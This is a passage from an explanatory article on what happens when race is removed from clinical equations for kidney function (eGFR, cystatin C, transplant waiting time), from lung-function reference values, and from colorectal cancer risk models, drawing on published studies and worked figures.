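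The developers refitted the whole equation to the patient data, so the new result falls between the two old ones. Leaving the race box blank in the 2009 equation would have given 54 here, whatever the patient's race. European laboratories have in effect chosen that option. *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes, reports that their professional federation still supports the 2009 equation but without separate values for Black patients, on the ground that fewer Black people live in Europe. Averaging the two old results, as respiratory societies did for lung function, would have given about 58.5, close to the refitted figure.

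The same arithmetic applies at the transplant threshold, an eGFR of 20. Under the 2009 equation, a 60-year-old man reached it at a creatinine of about 3.6 if he was Black and about 3.2 if he was not. Both now reach it at about 3.4, so Black patients qualify earlier than before and other patients qualify later.

### Errors in opposite directions

In 2021, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended that laboratories adopt the 2021 equation immediately. It relied mainly on a study by Inker and colleagues (2021), who developed the equation and compared its estimates with measured GFR in patients whose data they had not used to fit it. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* (Rungkitwattanakul, Evans and colleagues, 2025) cites the study's finding that the 2009 equation overestimated GFR in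 Black patients by 3.7 mL/min/1.73 m², while the 2021 equation underestimated it by 3.6.

The typical error for Black patients thus stayed almost the same size but changed direction. For non-Black patients, *CYSTATIN C* reports that the 2021 equation slightly overestimates GFR and is less accurate than the 2009 equation. A refit without race should produce these results if the groups differ in creatinine at the same GFR.

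The change was therefore hard to justify on accuracy alone. The case for it rests on how each kind of error affects patients. Overestimating kidney function can delay a diagnosis, a referral or a place on the waiting list, and Black Americans already have a far higher rate of kidney failure. Underestimating it can lead to an unnecessary diagnosis or deny someone a drug. For the 60-year-old Black man, subtracting 3.7 from the old result gives 59, and adding 3.6 to the new one gives 61. This rough correction puts his true GFR at about 60, and neither equation can settle whether he has the disease.

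Other studies disagree about the size and even the direction of the errors. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a meta-analysis of six studies, combined 23 comparisons of estimated and measured GFR in Black patients. Equations with a race term tended to overestimate GFR. The largest underestimate was 12.3 (interval 4.5 to 20.1). It came from the 2009 equation with its race factor simply dropped, and it is the best evidence against using the equation that way.

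These group averages are also small compared with the errors in individual estimates. Researchers commonly report the share of estimates that fall within 30% of measured GFR, a range of 42 to 78 for a person whose true GFR is 60. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, followed 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease and found that the common estimates corresponded poorly with measured function. Removing the race factor still brought patients to the threshold of 20 sooner.

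### What cystatin C adds

Race had served as a crude substitute for whatever raises creatinine apart from kidney disease. A better solution is to measure cystatin C, which depends less on muscle. Cells throughout the body release this small protein into the blood, and the kidneys clear it as they do creatinine. Like creatinine, it is an indirect marker of GFR, but it adds information about the individual patient that a racial category cannot provide.

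QxMD's *eGFR using the CKD-EPI Creatinine-Cystatin C Equation (2021)* gives the combined formula, in which C is cystatin C in milligrams per litre:

eGFR = 135 × min(S/κ, 1)^α × max(S/κ, 1)^−0.544 × min(C/0.8, 1)^−0.323 × max(C/0.8, 1)^−0.778 × 0.9961^age × 0.963 [if female]

Here α is −0.219 for women and −0.144 for men. The exponent on high creatinine is 0.544, down from 1.200 in the creatinine equation, which explains much of the benefit. If a man's creatinine is 10% higher because he has more muscle, the creatinine equation lowers his eGFR by about 11%, while the combined equation lowers it by about 5%. The 60-year-old with a creatinine of 1.4 would get an eGFR of 71 if his cystatin C were 1.0, but 54 if it were 1.4. The second test can put him on either side of the diagnostic threshold, and can change his eGFR by more than the race term did.

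In the study by Inker and colleagues, adding cystatin C reduced the underestimate for Black patients from 3.6 to 0.1. *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer*, a 2026 review, also concludes that the combined race-free equation is more accurate and leaves a smaller difference between Black and non-Black patients. The task force wanted laboratories to measure cystatin C more often, but according to Tufts Medicine's *Implementation of 2021 CKD EPI Equations* (2023), it recommended the test to confirm a creatinine result when a clinical decision requires it, and most patients still start with creatinine alone.

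A more accurate estimate does not always make access more equal. Ku and colleagues compared the time patients would have between becoming eligible for the transplant list and reaching kidney failure, when they can accumulate waiting time before needing dialysis. In *For Black Patients, Nixing ‘Race Adjustment’ May Improve Kidney Transplant Odds*, Leigh (2022) reports averages of 23 months for Black patients and 22 for white patients under the 2021 creatinine equation, compared with 21 and 26 months under the combined equation. Neither difference between Black and white patients was statistically significant, and the groups were small (122 to 350 patients each).

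If the wider gap is real, one explanation is that kidney disease progresses faster in Black patients. They would then have less time between an eGFR of 20 and kidney failure even if the equation were perfectly accurate. The creatinine equation underestimates their GFR, so they become eligible earlier, which may happen to offset the faster decline. The combined equation is preferable if the threshold should mean the same kidney function for everyone, but the less accurate creatinine equation might be preferable if the goal is to give patients equal time to find a kidney.

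### Diagnoses and drug doses

Oliver, Nee and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Race-Free Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimations on CKD Prevalence*, applied both equations to the records of 1.5 million adults in the US military health system. They counted people as having chronic kidney disease only if their eGFR had stayed below 60 for at least 90 days. With the race-free equation, the number of Black adults who met this definition rose by 58.1%, from 4,147 to 6,556. Among non-Black adults it fell by 30.4%, from 27,596 to 19,213.

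| eGFR | Decisions that can depend on it | Black adults, 2009 and 2021 equations | Non-Black adults, 2009 and 2021 equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45–59 | Diagnosis, exclusion as a kidney donor | 2,574 → 4,488 | 16,416 → 11,109 |
| 30–44 | Doses of some drugs | 1,065 → 1,468 | 8,444 → 6,075 |
| 20–29 | Referral to a specialist, metformin dose | 364 → 409 | 2,017 → 1,514 |
| Below 20 | Transplant listing | 144 → 191 | 719 → 515 |

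The estimated prevalence of the disease rose from 1.47% to 2.32% among Black adults under the new equation and fell from 2.26% to 1.58% among other adults. Oliver and colleagues had no measured GFR for these people, so they could not tell how many of the new diagnoses were correct, or how many of the 8,383 non-Black adults who lost a diagnosis had the disease.

The percentages also depend heavily on how kidney disease is defined. Oliver and colleagues cite a University of Washington study that found a 23.4% rise among Black patients, and a national projection of only 10.9%. Both relied on single blood tests, but the national projection also counted people with milder disease who had protein in their urine, and their diagnosis does not change when their eGFR does.

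A lower eGFR can make a patient ineligible for some medicines. Rungkitwattanakul and colleagues recalculated eligibility for diabetes drugs among 300 Black patients at a clinic in Washington, D.C., and found that one would lose access to metformin, the standard first treatment. In a simulation of 10,000 similar patients, 117 became ineligible to start dapagliflozin or finerenone, drugs that slow kidney disease. The effect was small partly because the average patient had an eGFR of about 80, far from any cutoff. Among people with advanced disease, the lower estimates from a race-free equation would make more patients ineligible for a drug that protects their kidneys.

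### Why referrals at Stanford did not change

Recalculating old results shows who crosses a threshold but not whether doctors then act differently. *Algorithmic Changes Are Not Enough* (Cusick, Chertow and colleagues, 2024) tested whether practice changed at Stanford Health Care, which adopted the 2021 equation on 1 December 2021. The computer system calculated the new eGFR automatically, so doctors received it without doing anything.

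The study covered 547,194 adults who had at least one creatinine or cystatin C result between January 2019 and September 2023. Cusick and colleagues used an interrupted time series, which estimates the trend before a change and tests whether later results depart from it. They modelled the rate of referrals to kidney specialists in each of 18 quarters, and did the same for visits:

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁Tₜ + β₂Aₜ + β₃Xₜ

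T is the number of quarters elapsed. A represents the new equation and is 0 before the change, 0.25, 0.50 and then 0.75 as the hospitals and clinics adopted it over nine months, and 1 afterwards. X is the median number of days between a referral and a visit. Cusick and colleagues included it because the wait had grown from 32 days in 2019 to 100 in 2023, and doctors may refer fewer patients when waits are long. The coefficient β₂ is the estimated effect of the new equation.

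Referrals hardly changed under the equation without the race term, although eGFR results did. For patients documented as Black, eGFR fell by 10% on average, and 18% of measurements moved to a more severe stage of kidney disease. For everyone else, it rose by 5%, and 12% of measurements moved to a less severe stage.

| Quarterly rate per 10,000 Black patients | With the 2021 equation (95% interval) | Expected if race had stayed in (95% interval) |
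|---|---|---|
| Referrals to a kidney specialist | 34 (29–39) | 38 (28–53) |
| Visits to a kidney specialist | 188 (175–201) | 189 (165–218) |

A lower eGFR should have produced more referrals, but the adjusted ratio of referral rates with and without the change was 0.84, which suggests a fall, if anything. The estimate is too imprecise to support much, since its interval of 0.57 to 1.23 allows for anything from a 43% fall to a 23% rise. Only 24,373 patients, 5% of the total, were documented as Black, and they had 687 referrals in the whole period, or fewer than 40 a quarter. The trend before the change also included the first year of the pandemic, when many patients stayed away from clinics.

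The null result is still plausible, because few reclassified patients were near a threshold for referral. Across the whole study, 58% of the changes in stage were between the two mildest stages, which are divided at an eGFR of 90. Doctors also consider protein in the urine, diabetes and blood pressure when deciding whether to refer. Cusick and colleagues cite earlier research in which Black patients already saw kidney specialists more often than white patients did, so a shortage of referrals may not have been the main cause of Black patients' worse outcomes. The study did not cover changes in transplant eligibility, where a single number has legal force.

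### Using race to give back waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for sharing donated organs in the United States, banned race-based eGFR calculations from 27 July 2022. The ban helped patients whose kidneys were still failing, but it did not restore the months or years of waiting time that Black candidates had already lost because race-based calculations had kept their eGFR above 20. OPTN therefore adopted a second policy to restore that time.

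Sources give different dates for this policy, but the organisations that ran it, UNOS and OPTN, agree. According to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*, the network's board approved the policy on 5 December 2022 and it took effect on 5 January 2023. Transplant programmes had until 3 January 2024 to finish reviewing their lists. OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* gives the same dates and adds that programmes must continue to assess newly listed candidates. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* dates the policy to December 2023. Obayemi and colleagues' abstract gives July 2022, the date of the earlier ban, though their paper later gives the right date.

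Under the policy described in *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate (eGFR)* (Poff, 2022), a programme searches a Black candidate's records for the earliest test at which the race-based eGFR was above 20 but a race-neutral one would have been 20 or below. The candidate's waiting time then starts on the date of that test, even if it was years before they joined the list. A candidate whose eGFR would have changed from 22 to 19 qualifies, but one whose eGFR would have changed from 14 to 11 does not, because both results are below the threshold.

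Committee members disagreed about candidates who had qualified by starting dialysis. Some wanted to exclude them, arguing that many had lost time because of a late referral, which can happen to patients of any race. Others replied that an inflated eGFR could have caused the late referral. The committees included dialysis patients but required documentation that they had crossed the threshold. This requirement ties the credit to the equation's effect and leaves other causes of delay uncorrected. The committees had also planned to make the reviews voluntary, but public comments persuaded them that a patient's credit should not depend on which hospital had listed them.

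The network accepted any race-neutral calculation, including the "non-Black" figure that many laboratories used to print beside the "Black" one. The choice of calculation matters for patients near the threshold. For example, a 60-year-old Black man with a creatinine of 3.3 had a race-based eGFR of 22.3. He would qualify with his non-Black figure of 19.2, but not with the 20.6 given by the 2021 equation. The policy was therefore somewhat more generous than requiring the 2021 equation would have been.

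Programmes could find the people whom the old equation had delayed only because their records still included race.

### What happened to transplants

Khazanchi and colleagues (2026) evaluated the policy in JAMA Internal Medicine. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026) reports that they studied 181,314 adults on the active waiting list, including 56,344 Black adults. Programmes made 21,119 modifications between January 2023 and June 2025. The median gain was 1.7 years, with half of the gains between 0.9 and 3.0 years, and the largest was 21.2 years.

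Like the Stanford team, the researchers used an interrupted time series, but they had national data and could compare Black candidates with all others. When the policy began, transplants rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings among Black candidates (95% interval 3.5 to 7.0), with no clear change among other candidates (95% interval −1.8 to 0.7). This comparison strengthens the case that the policy caused the rise, since a general increase in transplants would have appeared in both groups.

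The interval also bears on whether other candidates lost transplants when Black candidates gained them. Other candidates outnumbered Black candidates by more than two to one, so if every extra kidney had come from them, their transplant rate would have fallen by roughly 2.4 per 1,000, a drop outside the interval. A smaller loss remains possible. The supply of kidneys was growing, which makes it easier to move some patients up a list without visibly harming the rest.

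After the initial rise, the rate among Black candidates fell by 0.10 transplants per 1,000 listings a month. The rate among other candidates fell by the same amount, so whatever caused the decline apparently affected everyone, and Black candidates seem to have kept their relative gain. Pranav Garimella, chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund, told HCPLive in *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* that the policy had repaid a historical debt and that getting onto the list remained the harder problem. That repayment does not explain the decline, but it would explain why there was no second jump, since programmes could restore most of the lost time only once.

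The estimate relies on only about a year of data from before the policy, and the ban on race-based equations took effect in the middle of that year. The model also uses a sudden jump in January 2023, which can only approximate modifications that came gradually. OPTN's *6 month waiting time modification 1 year race neutral egfr monitoring report* counted 6,103 modifications by early July 2023, when only 12 of 232 active programmes had declared their reviews complete.

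Simpler comparisons show changes in the same direction but cannot separate the effects of the two policies. Li (2024), in *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, compared the two years before the July 2022 ban with the two years after it. The Black share of kidney transplants rose from 28.4% to 30.2%, and the share of newly listed Black candidates who had not yet started dialysis rose from 25.4% to 28.6%. A Black candidate's chance of receiving a deceased donor's kidney within a year of listing rose from 23.7% to 26.9%, while a white candidate's rose from 20.6% to 21.8%. Deaths on the waiting list fell for every group, including Black candidates, and Li does not credit the policy with the decline.

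Many Black candidates gained no waiting time. Jesse Schold found that 32% of Black candidates' listings received a modification and that the share varied between transplant centres, as Glasgow (2026) reports in *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting*. Some of the others had never had an eGFR that the race term kept above 20, but some had and no longer had the records to prove it. At Northwestern Medicine in Illinois, Obayemi and colleagues examined the records of 274 Black candidates whom the transplant network had flagged for review. They found that 109 gained time, while the centre could find no qualifying laboratory result for 104. Another nine had died, 26 had left the list, and 26 had already received a transplant.

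Old test results are easiest to find for people who had regular care before their kidneys failed. A patient who first learned of the disease in an emergency department and started dialysis that week may have none. Obayemi and colleagues did not find significant differences in insurance, education or neighbourhood deprivation between those who gained time and those who did not, though their sample was small. They suggest that centres employ staff to help patients retrieve results from other clinics and commercial laboratories.

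## Lung function reference values averaged across races

Equations that estimate kidney function used to include race. In lung testing, a machine measures how much air a patient can blow out, and race was used only afterwards, to set the healthy value that doctors compare the result with. Now that race has been removed from that comparison, healthy people of different races no longer get the same scores on average.

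### From a breath to a z-score

In spirometry, the patient takes a deep breath and blows it out as hard as possible. The machine records the volume exhaled in the first second (FEV1) and the total volume exhaled (forced vital capacity, or FVC). A low ratio of FEV1 to FVC suggests obstruction (narrowed airways), as in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Low volumes with a normal ratio have many possible causes, including restriction, in which the lungs cannot fill properly.

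A lung volume in litres is hard to interpret on its own, because taller people have bigger lungs and adults lose capacity as they age. Reference equations therefore predict how much a healthy person of the same age, sex and height would exhale. Doctors may express the measured value as a percentage of the predicted value, called "percent predicted", or as a z-score, which is how many standard deviations it lies from the predicted value.

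The standard method describes healthy people of each age and height by a typical value M, a relative spread S and a skewness L. The z-score is then

z = [(measured ÷ M)^L − 1] ÷ (L × S)

When L is 1, this is the percentage shortfall or excess divided by the usual percentage spread. Doctors conventionally consider a z-score below −1.645 abnormal. One healthy person in twenty in the reference population falls below that limit.

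### From four equations to one

Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, trace the first spirometry results by race to Samuel Cartwright, a pro-slavery plantation doctor who claimed a 20% "deficiency" in Black people's lungs. In 1974, Rossiter and Weill studied asbestos workers and proposed a correction factor of 1.132, which lowers the expected value for a Black worker by about 12%. They attributed the difference to body build, which implied it was harmless. In 1978, American workplace regulators required a race-specific factor in tests of cotton workers to stop employers from turning away Black applicants with healthy lungs.

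Clinics were slower to adopt such corrections. In a survey published in 1990, 53% of 181 American and Canadian laboratories applied none. The American and European respiratory societies began recommending race-specific equations in 2005.

The Global Lung Function Initiative, an international research group, developed the GLI-2012 equations. In *Multi-Ethnic Reference Values for Spirometry for the 3–95 Year Age Range*, Quanjer, Stanojevic and colleagues (2012) fitted them to data from 74,187 healthy non-smokers: 57,395 "Caucasians", 3,545 African Americans, 4,992 North East Asians and 8,255 South East Asians. *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis* reports that predicted values were 10–15% lower for African Americans than for White people. People outside the four groups, including those of mixed ancestry, got an average of the four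 equations.

These groups depended partly on which datasets fit together. The Caucasian group included Algerians, Tunisians and Mexicans, and a river in China divided North East Asians from South East Asians. There were no data from sub-Saharan Africa, and the Indian and Pakistani datasets did not agree well enough to use. Quanjer and colleagues also had to drop 63,031 French records because French law prohibits recording ethnicity.

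*A Race-neutral Approach to the Interpretation of Lung Function Measurements* (2023) introduced the replacement, GLI-Global, which uses the same data but takes only age, sex and height as inputs. The developers weighted each person by the inverse of their group's share of the records, so that the four groups contribute equally. One African American record therefore counts about 16 times as much as one White record. Without this weighting, the new equations would have been close to the White reference, because White people supplied 77% of the records.

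Building this race-free equation required data with race labels, because the weights depend on those labels. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* notes that "race neutral" means that the clinician no longer selects an equation by race, while the equation itself remains a composite of race-specific ones. Different groups or weights would give a different definition of normal, although Adibi and Sadatsafavi report that the developers maintain that the weights have little effect.

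### Why the scores now differ by race

Suppose healthy men of a certain age and height have an average FEV1 of 4.00 litres if they are White and 3.50 litres if they are Black, and the averaged reference predicts 3.80 litres for both. These figures are invented, but the gap is realistic. Let the spread S be 12% and the skewness L be 1.

| Patient | Measured FEV1 | z-score with separate references | z-score with the common reference |
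|---|---|---|---|
| Average healthy White man | 4.00 | 0 | +0.44 |
| Average healthy Black man | 3.50 | 0 | −0.66 |
| White man with low volume | 3.15 | −1.77 (abnormal) | −1.43 (normal) |
| Black man with low volume | 3.00 | −1.19 (normal) | −1.75 (abnormal) |

Separate references compare each man with the average for his own group, which removes the average difference between the groups from the z-score. The common reference subtracts the same 3.80 litres for both groups, so the difference remains. With separate references, 5% of healthy men in each group fall below the limit of normal. With the common reference, about 2% of healthy White men and 14% of healthy Black men do. The GLI-Global equations have wider limits of normal than this example assumes, which lowers both percentages but does not make them equal.

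GLI-Global therefore satisfies fairness through unawareness but not independence, because it does not use race as an input but produces scores that are related to race. The reverse is true of GLI-2012, which uses race as an input and produces scores that are unrelated to it.

The medical case for GLI-Global rests on sufficiency, the requirement that a given score mean the same thing for every patient. In 2012, Burney and Hooper found that Black and White people with the same FVC had the same risk of death. If that is right, a man who blows 3.00 litres should get the same score whatever his race, as he does with the common reference. With separate references, a White man who blows 3.00 litres scores −2.08 and a Black man −1.19. *Comparison of Race-Neutral versus Race-Specific Spirometry Equations for Evaluation of Child Asthma* also supports GLI-Global. Among 8,719 children, the rates of asthma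 and emergency visits at a given FEV1 score were more alike across racial groups with GLI-Global than with race-specific equations.

This evidence supports using a single reference for all races, but not GLI-Global in particular. Adibi and Sadatsafavi observe that a White-only reference applied to everyone would pass the same test, as would the raw volume in litres.

Sufficiency doesn't suit every use either. A doctor needs a score that predicts what will happen to the patient. An employer wants to know whether an applicant's lungs are healthy enough for the job. If Black applicants' smaller average lung volumes don't affect their work, comparing them with a common reference will exclude too many of them, which the 1978 cotton rule was meant to prevent. No single score can serve both purposes while health outcomes differ between races.

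### How much of the gap the average treats as harm

If Black Americans have smaller lungs partly because they have breathed dirtier air or done more dangerous work, a race-specific reference counts that damage as normal. If the difference is partly harmless, a reference that ignores it will label healthy people as ill. GLI-Global's developers did not try to estimate how much of the difference is damage and how much is harmless, but Adibi and Sadatsafavi argue that the equations contain an estimate anyway.

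They describe a person's lung function as an ideal value minus a deficit caused by social and environmental exposures. Let φ be the share of the gap between Black and White people that comes from a difference in those deficits. The φ that GLI-Global implies is the distance its prediction has moved from the Black reference towards the White one:

φ = (GLI-Global − GLI-2012 Black) ÷ (GLI-2012 White − GLI-2012 Black)

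In the example above, this is 0.30 ÷ 0.50, or 60%. To find the real figure, Adibi and Sadatsafavi used data on 9,878 adults from the 2007–2012 rounds of NHANES, a US government survey that includes interviews and physical examinations. The value of φ that best reproduced the GLI-Global z-scores was 62% for Black adults and 39% for Asian adults. In an earlier analysis of the same survey, they had attributed only 26.3% of the Black–White gap and 6.6% of the Asian–White gap to social conditions.

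On those figures, GLI-Global overcorrects. A reference that moved 26.3% of the way would predict about 3.63 litres for the Black men in the example, and the one who blew 3.00 litres would score −1.45, which is normal. But a laboratory would have to ask about race again to apply such a reference.

GLI-2012 also does poorly in this comparison, because it in effect sets φ at zero. If the true share is 26.3%, the old equations were wrong by 26 percentage points and the new ones by 36. The true share could be higher, because lungs grow through childhood and adolescence but a survey records people's circumstances at only one time, and any harm it failed to measure would be counted as a harmless difference.

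### Why predicting deaths cannot settle the matter

Researchers usually test a reference equation by comparing its predictions with the measured lung function of healthy volunteers. An averaged equation fails this test by design, since its predictions are too high for some groups and too low for others. Patients cannot be used for the same test because nobody knows what their lung function would be if they were healthy. Researchers have therefore compared how well scores from race-specific equations and from GLI-Global, the averaged equation, predict symptoms, hospital visits and death. The two have mostly performed about equally well, which supporters of GLI-Global have taken as a sign that removing race did no harm.

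Adibi and Sadatsafavi tested this reasoning with a plainly wrong reference that assigned everybody the same predicted FEV1, whatever their age, sex or height. They compared all three references among people who had smoked, had respiratory symptoms or had a diagnosed respiratory condition, using data from NHANES 2007–2012 and an earlier round of the survey, NHANES III. The table gives the AUC for each reference.

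| Outcome | GLI-2012 | GLI-Global | Same prediction for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 10 years (NHANES III) | 0.604 | 0.640 | 0.787 |
| Death within 30 years (NHANES III) | 0.568 | 0.592 | 0.747 |
| Hospital stay in the past year | 0.560 | 0.568 | 0.597 |
| Wheezing in the past year | 0.599 | 0.605 | 0.597 |

The wrong reference was by far the best at predicting death. Its scores rank people by how many litres they exhale, and old people exhale less and die sooner. A proper reference removes the effect of age, the best predictor of death, so that the score reflects the lungs. The wrong reference loses its advantage in predicting wheezing, which depends less on age. GLI-Global's smaller lead over GLI-2012 may have a similar cause, since race is also associated with mortality and GLI-Global leaves its effect in the score.

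Tracking lung function over time gives more direct evidence. In *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* (2025), GLI-Global reclassified 19.2% of Black patients from normal to abnormal. Their FEV1 declined about as fast as that of Black patients whom both equations classed as abnormal, which suggests that at least some of the new abnormal classifications reflect real disease. GLI-Global also reclassified 15.0% of White patients from abnormal to normal. The results for FVC were inconsistent in both groups.

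### Who gains and who loses

*Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* found that, at one medical centre, the share of Black patients classified as having restrictive impairment rose from 26.8% to 37.5% under GLI-Global, while the share of White patients fell from 22.6% to 18.0%.

U.S. projections based mainly on NHANES 2007–2012 show that switching to reference values averaged across races would change findings of impaired breathing for 12.5 million people. A lower score can help or hurt someone, depending on what it is used for.

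| Use of the score | Black Americans | White Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Low volumes without obstruction, which prompt more tests | 2.34 million more findings | 5.37 million fewer findings |
| COPD graded moderate or worse | 428,000 more people | 1.10 million fewer people |
| Veterans' disability payments | $1.10 billion more a year | $0.52 billion less a year |
| Eligibility for firefighting | 754,000 fewer people eligible | 1.27 million more people eligible |

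A Black veteran in the earlier example who blows 2.60 litres and has a normal ratio of FEV1 to FVC is at 74% of his predicted value under the separate reference and 68% under the common one. Under the common reference, the Department of Veterans Affairs would raise his disability rating from 10% to 30%, but a fire department that disqualifies applicants below 70% would reject him.

These totals overstate how many lives would change, because most of the people who would lose eligibility will never apply to a fire department, and spirometry alone does not diagnose a disease. The effect on payments is more concrete. About 216,000 Black veterans would gain, mostly between $2,000 and $4,100 a year, and about 150,000 White veterans would lose similar amounts. Mass General Brigham reports that Khazanchi and colleagues have also called for redress for workers whose compensation the race-based equations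 may have lowered. Their proposal resembles giving kidney patients back their waiting time.

Lung transplant candidates would have been affected less. Under the 2020 rules, when spirometry still counted towards priority, Black and Asian candidates would have moved up the waiting list by about 21 places on average and waited 4.3 fewer days, while White and Hispanic candidates would have moved down by about four places and waited 1.1 more days. The allocation score introduced in 2023 doesn't use spirometry.

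### Surgery for lung cancer

Removing a lobe of the lung can cure early lung cancer, but it leaves the patient with less capacity to breathe. Surgeons therefore estimate what percentage of the predicted FEV1 the patient will have after the operation. If the percentage is too low, they may advise against surgery, and the patient may lose a chance of cure.

A study led by Sidra Bonner, a surgical resident at the University of Michigan, found that 15 of 16 hospitals that operated on African American patients with lung cancer used race-corrected lung function values. For those hospitals' patients, a race-free equation would have lowered percent predicted FEV1 by 9.2% before surgery and 7.6% after it.

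Bonner's team then randomly assigned 225 American surgeons to read one of three versions of the same case. The patient's lungs were identical in each, but the versions used different reference equations to calculate the percentage that would remain after surgery.

| Reference used in the case | Predicted FEV1 remaining after surgery | Surgeons who recommended removing the lobe |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 49% | 79.2% |
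| Other or multiracial | 45% | 61.7% |
| Race-free | 42% | 52.8% |

The design shows that the number itself changed the surgeons' advice, at least on paper, but not which advice was better. Bonner supports removing race from the test, but warns in Goodwin's *Impacts of the removal of race-correction in lung pulmonary function tests* that surgeons may now overestimate the danger to Black patients, who already receive less surgery for lung cancer. It is also possible that the old figures led surgeons to operate on people who were too frail. Studies of actual operations have not resolved this, since race-specific and race-free scores predict complications about equally well.

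If surgeons developed their cutoffs while using race-corrected values, they have little reason to keep the same cutoffs for values calculated another way. Cooper and Stanojevic (2026), who helped develop GLI-Global, accept in *Author Reply* that the limitations of all reference equations require the profession to re-evaluate threshold-based decisions. Until it does, a change meant to reveal untreated lung disease in Black patients may prevent some of them from having an operation.

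### Replacing race with measurements

Cystatin C gave kidney doctors a measurement that could replace much of what race had contributed to their equations. In *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations*, Shah, Diao and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar measurement for lung testing. They studied 159,893 healthy non-smokers aged 40 to 80. Nearly all were from UK Biobank, a large British research cohort, and 3,367 were from NHANES.

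After adjustment for age and sex, Black participants' FVC was 871 millilitres lower than White participants' in the British data and 687 millilitres lower in the American data. Standing height explained only 17% of the difference in Britain and 5% in the United States. Sitting height, which reflects the length of the trunk, explained a further 8% and 26%, respectively. Income, education and exposure to smoke explained almost nothing more once Shah and colleagues had accounted for standing and sitting height.

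They then trained prediction models on the British data, adding one input at a time, and tested them on other participants from both countries. The table gives the average error in predicted FVC, in litres.

| Inputs | Black, UK Biobank | Black, NHANES | Hispanic, NHANES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex and standing height | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Sitting height added | 0.68 | 0.55 | No clear change |
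| Waist circumference added | 0.65 | 0.47 | No clear change |
| Immigration status added | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

The body measurements improved predictions for Black participants in both countries. Immigration status greatly improved predictions for Black participants in Britain but not in the United States, where it made predictions for Hispanic participants much worse. Shah and colleagues attribute this to differences between the two cohorts, and their data suggest a more specific explanation. In UK Biobank, 70% of Black and 89% of Asian participants were immigrants, compared with 4% of White participants, so immigration status was a strong proxy for race, and the model could learn that immigrants have smaller lungs. In NHANES, 62% of Hispanic participants were immigrants, but their lungs were no smaller than White participants' after adjusting for height, so the model would have underestimated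 their lung function.

Adding race back as an input tests how much the measurements left unexplained. For Black participants in NHANES, adding race cut the error by 29.5% when the model had standing height alone, but by only 0.9% when it also had sitting height and waist circumference. In UK Biobank, adding race to the model with all three measurements still cut the error by 40.3%. For Hispanic participants, who had to be classed as "Other" under the British categories, adding race increased the error by up to 35.6%.

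The American result, in which sitting height appears to replace race almost completely, has a weakness. The 2007–2008 round of NHANES lacked sitting height, so Shah and colleagues estimated it with a model that used race as one of its inputs. The estimates for those participants therefore carried some information about race.

Their measure of success also favours any input that brings predictions closer to the measured values of apparently healthy people, whatever explains the difference. Waist circumference changes over a lifetime, and a reference that adjusts for it may treat the effect of weight gain on breathing as normal. Sitting height carries a similar risk because body proportions partly reflect nutrition and illness in childhood. If poverty shortened a patient's trunk and restricted the growth of the lungs inside it, an equation that uses sitting height would classify the smaller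 lungs as healthy, just as the race-specific equations did.

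## Colorectal cancer models with and without race

The kidney and lung equations used race to adjust a measurement. Most cancer models instead use it as an ordinary predictor, and the outcome they predict is an event that later appears in the patient's records. Researchers can therefore fit one model with race and another without it, and count the patients each would have missed. Two American studies did this for colorectal cancer. One predicted whether a tumour would return after surgery, and the other predicted who would develop the disease.

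### Predicting a tumour's return

After surgery for colorectal cancer, patients have tests for years in case the cancer returns. A model that predicts recurrence can direct the closest follow-up to those who need it most. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, examined what happens when such a model leaves out race. They studied 4,230 patients who had surgery between 2008 and 2013 and belonged to Kaiser Permanente Southern California, an insurer that runs its own hospitals. The cancer returned within three years in 9.5% of White patients, 12.5% of Asian and Pacific Islander patients, 13.0% of Hispanic patients and 13.8% of Black patients.

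Khor and colleagues built four models from the same clinical facts, such as the tumour's stage and the number of affected lymph nodes. The first omitted race. The second included it and let its effect vary with stage, and the third let race change the effect of every input. The fourth was a separate model for each racial group. Khor and colleagues counted a patient as low risk if the predicted three-year risk of recurrence was below 5%. They set this threshold low because missing a recurrence does far more harm than an unnecessary test.

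| False negative rate | Race omitted | Race included | Race interacts with every input | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 8.1% | 8.4% |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 8.5% | 8.3% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 10.2% | 8.3% |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 7.6% | 9.5% |

The unaware model missed 3.1% of recurrences among White patients and about three to four times that share in the other groups. Without race, the model averaged risk across groups. White patients made up 53% of the cohort and had a lower recurrence rate, so averaging lowered the other groups' predictions, and some patients whose own risk was above the 5% threshold were predicted to be below it. Averaging also raised White patients' predictions, which brought some whose own risk was below 5% into closer follow-up. That is why the model missed so few recurrences among White patients.

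Including race did not reduce the total number of missed recurrences. Applying the rates in the table to the approximate number of recurrences in each group gives about 34 missed recurrences for the model without race and 35 for the model with it. Adding race raises the number from about 7 to 17 among White patients and lowers it from about 27 to 18 among everyone else. For Black patients, the difference is roughly one person.

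The next table gives the share of patients whose cancer returned, first among those marked high risk and then among those marked low risk.

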